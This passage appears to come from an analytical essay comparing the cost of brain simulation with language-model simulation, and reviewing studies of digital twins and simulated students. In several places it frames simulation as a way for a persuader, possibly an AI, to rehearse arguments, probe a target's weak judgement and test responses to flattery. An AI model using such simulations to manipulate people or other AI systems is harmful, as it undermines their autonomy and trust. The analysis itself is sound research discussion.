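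| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Over 145,000 nodes of Fugaku | Up to 32 |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 |
| Human brain scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
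| Human brain scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported |

The mouse run provides a rough check on the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the run sustained 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It took 32 seconds to compute each second of brain activity, so each simulated second required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 25 billion per neuron. At the same rate per neuron, simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a fifth of the roadmap's 10²². The agreement may be partly luck, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum and may need fewer compartments than a mouse's cortical cells.

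These runs also show why a machine with enough theoretical FLOP/s may be too slow. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku sustained a little more of the machine's peak. In both cases the processors spend much of their time waiting for data, because each spike requires very little arithmetic but has to reach thousands of other neurons scattered across the machine's memory. Hardware trends are making this worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

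Feng and colleagues saved memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. Their model draws its synapses at random within limits set by brain scans, so the program can discard them and recreate them from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method would not work for a copy of Ruth, because her synapses do not come from a seed and a computer would have to store every one. At an assumed eight bytes each, 100 trillion synapses need 800 terabytes. LineShine has more than ten times that, so storing her synapses would be feasible if anyone had measured them. The synapses in CerebroSim never change, but those in her copy would have to change with experience for it to form lasting memories.

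The number of neurons is a poor guide to fidelity. Shiu and colleagues' model of the fruit fly's brain has only about 127,000 neurons, of the simplest spiking kind, but its wiring comes from a real fly. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, and 91% of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modern GPU could handle a fly's brain. The human-scale models have wiring inferred from scans that cannot resolve single neurons, and nobody has shown that any of them thinks.

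In the human-scale run of 2024, Lu and colleagues fitted their network to brain scans taken while participants judged emotional pictures, and the network's predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.66. A far smaller statistical model might do as well on that task. But coarser models do not always take less computing. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, notes that a small network of simple spiking neurons can take almost as little computing as an elaborate model that replaces individual neurons with averages.

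### Energy

The supercomputer Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, according to the TOP500 list. If the mouse simulation drew that much for 32 seconds, it used 960 million joules to simulate one second of activity in a mouse's cortex. A whole human brain runs on 20 watts, so it uses 20 joules in a second, about 48 million times less.

If each of the 14,012 GPUs in the 2024 human-scale run drew 300 watts, together they would draw 4.2 megawatts. Simulating an hour of brain time would take 65 to 119 hours and use 270 to 500 megawatt-hours, which would cost $27,000 to $50,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in the same hour. The simulation would therefore use about 14 to 25 million times as much energy as the brain, even with the simplest kind of neuron and far fewer synapses than a real brain has.

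Matching only the brain's abilities might take much less energy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs can perform over 10²⁰ FLOP/s of low-precision arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ per GPU. Each GPU draws up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, and if software could use the chip fully, a computer could match human performance on about 35 times the brain's power.

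### An hour of conversation, worked through

A behavioural simulation takes far less computing than either. If a language model plays one party in an hour-long conversation, at about 150 words a minute, the two speakers say 9,000 words between them, or roughly 12,000 tokens.

Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in their 2020 work on how language models improve with size. It leaves out the extra work of looking back over earlier text, which adds perhaps a tenth for a conversation of this length. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active ones. With 10¹¹ active parameters, an illustrative figure, the conversation takes

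2 × 10¹¹ × 12,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the same hour, 1,500 times as many, so the computing needed to match one brain could run 1,500 such conversations at once.

Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they reply. If a model produces 100 hidden tokens for every token of conversation, it processes about 1.2 million tokens in the hour and uses 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

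| Assumed brain FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP in an hour | Cost ratio, conversation only | Cost ratio, with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1/1,500 | 1/15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/150,000 | 1/1,500 |

The result varies by a factor of a million across the table's six cases. The simulation takes more computing than the person only when the estimate for the brain is the lowest one and the simulation uses long hidden reasoning. In the other five cases it takes less, usually by a wide margin.

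The comparison favors the simulation in two ways. First, it counts everything the brain does in the hour, including seeing and sitting upright, but counts only the computing the model does to produce words. If the two speakers sat in silence, the brain would do about as much computing as before and the model none. Second, it ignores how closely the hour of plausible conversation produced with 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP resembles what Ruth would have said.

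The calculation also leaves out training, which takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training this model on 10¹³ tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as many as a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in about 190 years. That computation is spread over every use of the model, so it adds little to any one conversation.

The simulation can even use less energy than the brain. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need six seconds for the conversation without hidden reasoning, and would use about 4,200 joules. The brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. Chips that serve only a few users at a time run much less efficiently, but at 5% of peak speed the model would still use less than half as much energy as the brain. With hidden reasoning, however, the model would use about six times as much energy as the person, even at 40% of peak speed.

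Prices per token vary widely between models. If a million tokens cost $10, the conversation costs 12 cents, or about $12 with the hidden reasoning.

### AI targets

A simulator that has an AI target's weights (the values of its parameters) can run an exact copy with the same amount of computing as the target uses, so nobody has to estimate what a brain does. A model with 10¹¹ total parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in the 288 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU.

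Running many copies together can take less chip time per copy than running one alone. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and it can use the same read for many conversations. A simulator running 1,000 copies can therefore use more of its chips' capacity than a simulator running only one. A commercial developer gets the same benefit by serving many customers at once, so the simulator has no advantage over the developer in this respect.

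Without the target's weights, the simulator has to buy replies from the target's developer, if the developer sells them at all. The developer sets the price and can see the questions.

The owner of a newer model may be able to run an older one with a small share of the computing budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the newer model has 10¹² active parameters and thinks for 10,000 tokens before an important decision. That takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 200-token reply from an older model with 10¹¹ active parameters takes 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the computing used for one of the newer model's decisions could produce 500 replies from an exact copy of the older model. Reading a long prompt before each reply would reduce the number of replies, unless the simulator saved the older model's state after the prompt and reused it.

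### Falling prices and equal scores

AI is also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2025 tracked the price of models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. An hour's conversation of 12,000 tokens would have cost 24 cents at the first price and less than a tenth of a cent at the second. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

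The 7-cent model was a small Google model that reached the same score as GPT-3.5 with different weights and training, so its price does not show that an old model becomes hundreds of times cheaper to simulate within two years. Faster chips account for only a little of the drop, because arithmetic speed grows about threefold in two years at the rate Zanichelli and colleagues give. Most of the rest probably came from smaller, better-trained models, along with more efficient software and thinner profit margins. The owner of the old weights benefits from faster chips and better software, but a smaller replacement does not reduce the number of FLOP that the original needs.

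Two models with the same score can also behave quite differently. If each gets 65 out of 100 questions right, they might succeed on the same 65 or share as few as 30. If their successes were independent, exactly one model would be right on about 45 questions. Even where both are wrong, they may choose different wrong answers. A persuader may care most about these cases, because it wants to know where the target's judgement fails, and a model with the same score but different mistakes would predict failures in the wrong places.

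The exam also doesn't measure most of the behavior that matters for a simulation, such as how the target responds to flattery or whether it gives in when someone repeats a request. Two developers can train models that get the same exam score but behave quite differently.

A small model trained on the older model's replies can be a closer stand-in. But it is likely to be least reliable on arguments unlike those in its training data, which are often the ones a persuader most wants to test. To be sure how the older model would respond to those arguments, the simulator has to run the older model itself.

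## How accurately language models predict particular people

A language model can play one side of an hour-long conversation with far less computation than a brain uses in that hour. The saving is of little use if the real person would have said something else. To measure how often the model gets this wrong, researchers have it answer a set of questions as a particular person and compare its answers with that person's own.

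### Simulations built from interviews

The best-known test is the Stanford project, in which a language model simulated 1,052 American adults using transcripts of two-hour interviews. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life story and their views on current issues, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also answered the long-running General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated them all two weeks later. The simulated people took the same tests. Stanford HAI reported that they matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

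The repeat session makes it possible to account for participants' inconsistency. If they change a fifth of their answers within two weeks, a simulation that gets four-fifths of the answers right predicts them about as well as their own earlier answers do. But scoring the simulation as a percentage of participants' consistency doesn't show how well it could score with no information about the person.

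*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the raw scores. Their 2026 rewrite uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the model and includes more comparisons. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to participants' own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and participants' consistency |
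|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | None |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the relative measure, without an interview or a language model. A model given only demographic facts does hardly better. Adding the interview raises the score to 87%, which closes about half of the remaining gap. The interview therefore does improve predictions of individuals, but by less than one might think from the 87% score alone.

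A good enough model could predict participants' answers better than their own earlier answers do, so their consistency is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If a woman would say yes to a question 80% of the time, two of her answers would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulator that always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time.

Much of the gain comes from questions that the interview touches on. Park and colleagues estimate that participants state the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Even when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

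The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. The simulations were off partly because the model's choices were more rational than people's.

### Digital twins in new studies

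In this field, a digital twin is a language model with a detailed record of one real person in its prompt. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test than the Stanford one. Their 1,784 participants were Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The researchers asked these people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared 164 outcomes.

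Accuracy here measures closeness, so an answer of 6 where the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins, which had each person's record of answers, averaged 0.748. The same model without information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. With only fourteen demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers in the record added almost nothing on this measure.

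Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The original Stanford study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across each person's answers to different questions, which mostly measures how well a model predicts which questions get high answers from everyone.

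The twins' answers also varied too little, with less variation than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the people than to those people's own answers. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help. Even at estimating the whole group's average answer, the twins were only about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

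### How a high score can contain nothing personal

Predictions can be highly accurate while containing no information about anyone in particular. For example, three people rate three statements from 0 to 10.

| | "I trust doctors" | "I enjoy local news" | "Fuel taxes should rise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Omar | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Lena | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Item mean | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A simulator that predicts the item mean, which is the average answer to a question, would predict 8, 5 and 2 for all three people. It is off by two-thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 93%, and its predictions correlate at about 0.96 with each person's answers across the three questions. But because it makes the same predictions for everyone, it can't identify Omar as the most open to a fuel tax.

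A simulator could instead rank the three people perfectly on every question but always answer one point too low. Its accuracy would be 90%, lower than that of the simulator that ignores the person, but someone who wanted to know whom to approach about fuel taxes should still prefer it.

Researchers have rarely checked whether language models predict a person's answers better than the item mean, which is the average answer to each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical studies that use language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate the item mean would have been.

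### Separating the person from the question

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts, in three steps:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The researchers first subtracted each item's mean from each person's answer to remove what everyone shares. Omar answered 3 on fuel taxes and the item mean is 2, so his deviation is +1. The researchers then used the squared correlation to measure how well the model's predictions track these deviations. They did this for four public datasets, using predictions or models that earlier studies had released.

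| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new digital-twin studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The same group's earlier survey, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Political attitudes in 2016, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted better than the language model in all four datasets. The model's small success with deviations was still real, since the 4.4% fell to almost nothing when the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions in the new twin studies to other participants.

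The comparison favours the item mean in one way, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question. A simulator given a new question doesn't have those answers and must rely on the model's guess. Those guesses were fairly good in the new twin studies, where the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.77 across 133 questions.

The second step separates lasting differences between people from inconsistency, using participants' answers to the same question asked twice in the earlier survey, typically about four weeks apart. The stable signal, which is the part of a deviation that both answers share, made up 61.2% of the variance, and the other 38.8% was noise. Predicting the stable signal perfectly would therefore explain 61.2% of the variance, compared with the model's 5.3%. A person's own earlier answer would explain only about 37% (0.612²) because it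 also contains noise.

In the third step, the person signal is someone's general tendency to answer high or low, and the person-by-item signal is everything stable that is particular to one question. Ruth might rate most things generously (person signal) but dislike fuel taxes more than that tendency would suggest (person-by-item signal). Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal, the person signal accounted for 6.4 and the person-by-item signal for 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, compared with 58% for people's earlier answers to the same questions.

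These results look much worse for language models than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations clearly beat always guessing the most common answer. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model in the earlier survey recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The General Social Survey also asks mostly about attitudes and circumstances, which are easier to infer from a person's politics and life story than, say, their answer to a probability puzzle.

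The model may matter as well. Park and colleagues used a much newer one than any in the table, and found that its answers could be specific to the person being simulated. Given only demographic facts, its answers matched those of a generic simulation more often (75%) than those of the actual person (61%), as the digital twins' answers had. Given the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person's more often (73%) than the generic simulation's (64%). Nobody has yet applied the full decomposition to these simulations, so it is unclear how much of the person-by-item signal they recover.

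### Richer descriptions and further training

Telling the model more about a person improves its predictions only a little. In the new twin studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the deviations with no information about the person, 2.2% with 14 demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of more than 500 answers. Even the full record left almost all of the stable signal unexplained. Instructing the model to reason step by step did not raise the figure, and neither did using four other models.

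Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, has had mixed results. In the Stanford data, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions. Its accuracy for people outside the training data rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. Fine-tuning with demographic facts alone reached only 62.2%. The method therefore needed both a rich record of the person and other people's answers to the same questions.

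In the data that Ahn and colleagues examined, fine-tuning made models' answers vary about as much as people's do, but made the models worse at predicting which person would give which answer. Peng's team had trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers and then tested it on the new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. For a fine-tuned twin in the earlier survey, that signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

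Predictions are also worse for new questions. One model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6% of the deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others. A small general-purpose model without that training explained 1.8% in the same 40. The trained model's result on the 40 other experiments is the relevant one for predicting how a target would respond to something new.

### Replacing some of the people in a study

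Statisticians can measure the value of predictions about people by how many real participants the predictions could replace. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, applied this measure to 12 behavioural experiments in which participants saw one of two versions of a task. They used language-model twins of the same group of Americans throughout. A twin can replace measurements only if it predicts who will answer above or below the average for their version. Even with unlimited predictions, twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's after subtracting those averages.

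If researchers recruit only 90% of the people they planned for, the twins can make up the loss only if ρ² exceeds 0.1, or ρ exceeds about 0.32. The median ρ across the 12 full-sized experiments was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins could not make up a 10% shortfall in any of them.

One experiment tested framing, in which people respond differently to the same choice depending on how it is described. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but their correlation with individual people was 0.003. They can therefore be used to choose the description that works better on a group, but not to predict which people in the group it will sway.

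Wang and colleagues then tried an easier subject, how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, which is obviously connected to a participant's own party. The correlations were higher but still modest. GPT-5.4 reached 0.22, up from 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini, while a newer Qwen model did slightly worse than the previous one.

Simulated groups can also reproduce a human group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its individual members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models played a repeated game where each player chooses whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The model closest to the human average reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But on one network the spread between individual players was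 less than half that among humans (0.07 against 0.17), and the simulated players reacted to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Most language models are trained to be helpful assistants, so a model trained directly on people's choices might predict them better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, which took about five days on a single GPU. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back.

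Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These percentages are converted from the paper's average log-likelihoods.) Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also improved on Llama in experiments unlike any in its training, including one on logical reasoning.

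In the main test, Centaur could see each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. Someone who has just taken three risky bets may well take a fourth, and a model can learn this without knowing anything else about them. A twin facing a new question has no such choices to use. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base for their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because it builds on an older model. Centaur's test is more like the situation of a persuader partway through a conversation, who has already heard several replies.

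Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is on the way to modelling behaviour without modelling cognition. Binz and colleagues can point out that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better after the extra training. The dispute matters less for a simulator used only to predict the next choice, provided that Centaur stays accurate in the situations being simulated.

The broader evidence suggests that specialised models reproduce groups better than individuals. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. General-purpose models tended to predict individuals more accurately but underestimated how much people differ, while models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that diversity. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on varied behavioural data improved both individual predictions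 and diversity.

Companies make larger claims. Joon Sung Park, who led the Stanford project, now runs Simile, which sells simulations of customers and other populations. In an interview for Latent Space's *Simulation*, he put frontier models at around 50% to 60% accuracy for the general population and as low as 20% to 30% for some niche groups, and spoke of raising that to 85%. His paper is better evidence. In it, a frontier model matched 60.4% of survey answers when given demographic facts and 72.8% when given an interview and survey answers, so much of the weakness he describes may come from giving models too little information about each person. Simile's clients mostly ask about populations, and a model can get a population's average right while getting individuals wrong.

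### What the shortfall is made of

For the earlier survey of the digital-twin group, Ahn and colleagues also tested a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, using the same personal records that the language model had. For each question, the regression was fitted on other participants' data to estimate how the records relate to the answers. It explained 15.4% of the deviations, compared with the model's 5.3%. If the regression's share includes the deviations the model explained, the total divides up roughly as follows.

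| Part of the deviations | Share | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the language model | 5.3% | Already recovered |
| Explained only by the regression | 10.1% | Better use of the records, with other people's answers to learn from |
| Stable, but explained by neither | 45.9% | New information about the person, or better inference from the records |
| Noise | 38.8% | Perhaps information about the person's mood or circumstances on the day |

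Human inconsistency explains a large part of the shortfall in accuracy, but not most of it. Some of what the researchers count as noise may have causes that an observer could notice, such as a bad night's sleep or a real change of mind. A simulator that talked to the person that day might predict some of this variation, but a larger model using only last month's records would not.

Part of the shortfall comes from the model. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini each viewer's ratings of up to 250 films and asked it to predict their ratings of 250 others. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.349 across viewers. Adding the viewer's ratings of the other films in the second set to the prompt raised this to 0.406. The researchers then tried using those extra ratings in a regression instead. They fitted it to GPT-4.1-mini's predicted ratings, to learn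 how liking one film goes with liking the rest, and applied it to each viewer's real ratings of the other films. This raised the correlation to 0.516 without using any human ratings of the film being predicted.

The twins' answers therefore contained useful knowledge about which tastes go together, but the model did not apply it well to individual people. The same method raised the correlation for a set of fine-tuned twins from 0.058 to 0.299. A regression takes very little computing compared with a language model, so a lack of computing power was not the obstacle in these cases.

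The largest share, 45.9%, is the hardest to assign because Ahn and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. A record of someone's politics and personality has little bearing on many particular questions, so the gap between the policy questions and the others suggests that much of the information is missing, in which case more computing could not recover it.

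More computing might help a model draw subtler inferences from a long record, or allow training on much more human behaviour. So far, the gains from newer models have been uneven. Predictions based on the Stanford interviews reached 85% of participants' own consistency in the original study and 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, although the two versions may differ in other ways. Adding the survey answers to the interview raised the Claude result to 92%. On this evidence, a simulator with spare resources would probably gain more from learning about its target than from running a larger model on the information it already has.

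## Why stronger models often simulate weaker minds badly

To imitate weak play or bad arithmetic, a simulator has to make the same mistakes in the same places, and being skilled at a task isn't enough to know where someone else will go wrong. A chess grandmaster can see everything on the board that a beginner sees without knowing what the beginner will miss, and a maths teacher can do every sum on a test without knowing which ones a pupil will get wrong.

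### Why random mistakes make a poor imitation

Some pupils never learn to borrow when they subtract. In each column they take the smaller digit from the larger one, whichever is on top.

| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 85 − 32 | 53 | 53 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 |
| 60 − 27 | 33 | 47 |

Suppose a pupil uses a faulty subtraction rule that gives wrong answers only when a problem requires borrowing, as ten of the 20 problems on a test do. A simulator that solves every problem correctly matches her answers on the other ten. If it then spoils half of its answers at random, it gets her score but matches only about five of her answers, because it spoils about half of the ones she gets right and its random errors almost never match hers. A simulator that follows her rule matches all 20, and the rule takes no more computation than correct subtraction, so the main difficulty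 is finding out what the rule is.

If the target gets a fraction p of the answers right and the simulator gets a fraction q right, with errors unrelated to the target's, both are right on a fraction pq, which is highest when q is 1. When there are many possible wrong answers, the two rarely give the same one, so random errors bring the simulator's average score closer to the target's but make its individual predictions worse. Matching the average may be good enough for someone who only wants to know how many pupils will pass.

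Before language models, designers of simulated students wrote the students' rules by hand. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, explain that this scaled badly because designers had to anticipate every error. They also cite a review that found that almost half of the studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019 had no formal validation.

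A language model can play a pupil without being given a catalogue of errors, but *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which a broadly capable model cannot set aside what it has learned when it plays a novice. Its mistakes therefore tend to be superficial departures from expert reasoning, whereas a real novice's often come from a stable misconception.

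### Language models playing schoolchildren

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 who had taken reading tests. The prompt told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

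The researchers then randomly changed right answers from two of the models to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. To check whether the simulated pupils found the same questions hard, they ranked the questions by how many simulated pupils got them right and compared this with the ranking for real pupils. The correlations were 0.065 and 0.090, lower than before the change. The rankings from two separate halves of the real pupils had a correlation of 0.845.

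Part of the problem may be that the models gave the most likely answer each time. If each question is answered correctly by 70% of pupils, the most likely answer is always the correct one, and a simulator that always gives it will score 100%, even if it could state the exact odds. To reproduce the pupils' scores, it would have to give a wrong answer 30% of the time.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking 21 models directly how hard each question was. It used more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test, all with difficulty ratings based on real test-takers. The models saw each question with its correct answer, so they did not have to solve it or play a role. Their estimates still had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties.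 GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34.

Li and colleagues also had the models take the tests while playing weak, average or strong students. These instructions typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT maths questions right without a role and 91.4% when playing a weak student. In the medical exam, more than nine in ten models correctly answered 70% of the questions that people found hardest, so one could learn little from the models' mistakes about where people struggle.

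Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates across student roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to averaging out noise, since no single role reliably improved the estimates.

### Making a model fail in the right places

Taking information away from a model can make it fail more like a child. Balog and Bakken had each model read a text and write down at most four facts, then removed the text and made the model answer from the facts alone. For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the gap between simulated and real average scores fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1.

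The memory limit produced roughly the right number of mistakes, but predicted which questions the pupils would find hard little or no better than guessing. The rankings of question difficulty correlated with the pupils' at 0.295 for this model and 0.370 for the best of the six, while random guessing reached 0.319. Guessing probably does so well because a lucky guess is most likely on a true-or-false question and least likely when the pupil has to tick every correct box, which is also the format the pupils found hardest.

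In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) tried to control which skills a model appears to lack. They gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of school maths skills, such as fractions, that a simulated student had kept or lost. They then measured how far the model's accuracy on each skill was from its target, which was 100% for kept skills and 0% for lost ones. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and about 0.5 is chance. Instructions alone or worked examples alone gave errors of 0.46 to 0.59. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.08 for fourth-grade and 0.12 for fifth-grade maths.

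Claude followed the lists most closely. In the fourth-grade test, its accuracy on lost skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level, while its accuracy on other skills stayed near normal. GPT-4o still answered 38% of the fourth-grade fraction questions correctly when it was supposed to have lost that skill. Its accuracy on the fourth-grade skills it was supposed to keep was also 4 percentage points lower than expected.

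Claude's scores are oddly low for an imitation of a pupil who has forgotten fractions. Each question had four options, so such a pupil would get about 25% right by guessing. To score far below that, a model generally has to identify the right answer and avoid it. A real pupil might also score below 25% if a wrong option matched a misconception, but the benchmark does not check which wrong option the model chooses.

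A more drastic method removes knowledge from the model itself. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to favour plausible wrong answers to questions about Python programming. Training it this way on a tenth of the questions on 16 common topics lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 75%, and using four-tenths or more lowered it to below 50%. Some of the resulting mistakes were coherent, such as the explanation that a command for linking two error messages exists to hide the first one from attackers.

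The training did not use beginners' answers, so nothing in the method ties these mistakes to the ones beginners make. Song and colleagues meant to preserve the model's knowledge of six other topics but give no separate score for them, so the damage to that knowledge is unknown. They also leave a comparison with prompting to future work. Further teaching restored only part of what the model had lost.

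A more direct way to simulate a weaker mind is to give the model records of a particular person's mistakes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, gave language models 40 past programming exercises from each student. The model worked out which concepts the student had mastered, predicted how the student would do on a new exercise, then wrote a program containing the expected mistakes and revised it up to three times. In a test on 15 students, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time about whether a student would succeed, compared with at most 47% when it used the same records in simpler ways.

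That result is probably not typical. The simpler methods did no better than chance, and the full procedure reached only 56% to 65% with three other models. The weaker students were also harder to simulate. The procedure took about 20 minutes per student for ten exercises, so imitating the students probably took far more computation than solving the exercises would have.

Training on examples may work better than prompting. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning substantially improved simulated students.

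### Losing the part in conversation

Most of these tests used separate questions, but someone who wants to influence a target needs to rehearse a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Every conversation contained at least one reply that broke the pupil's assigned profile. In each of the three lessons, between 37% and 67% of these lapses showed knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have.

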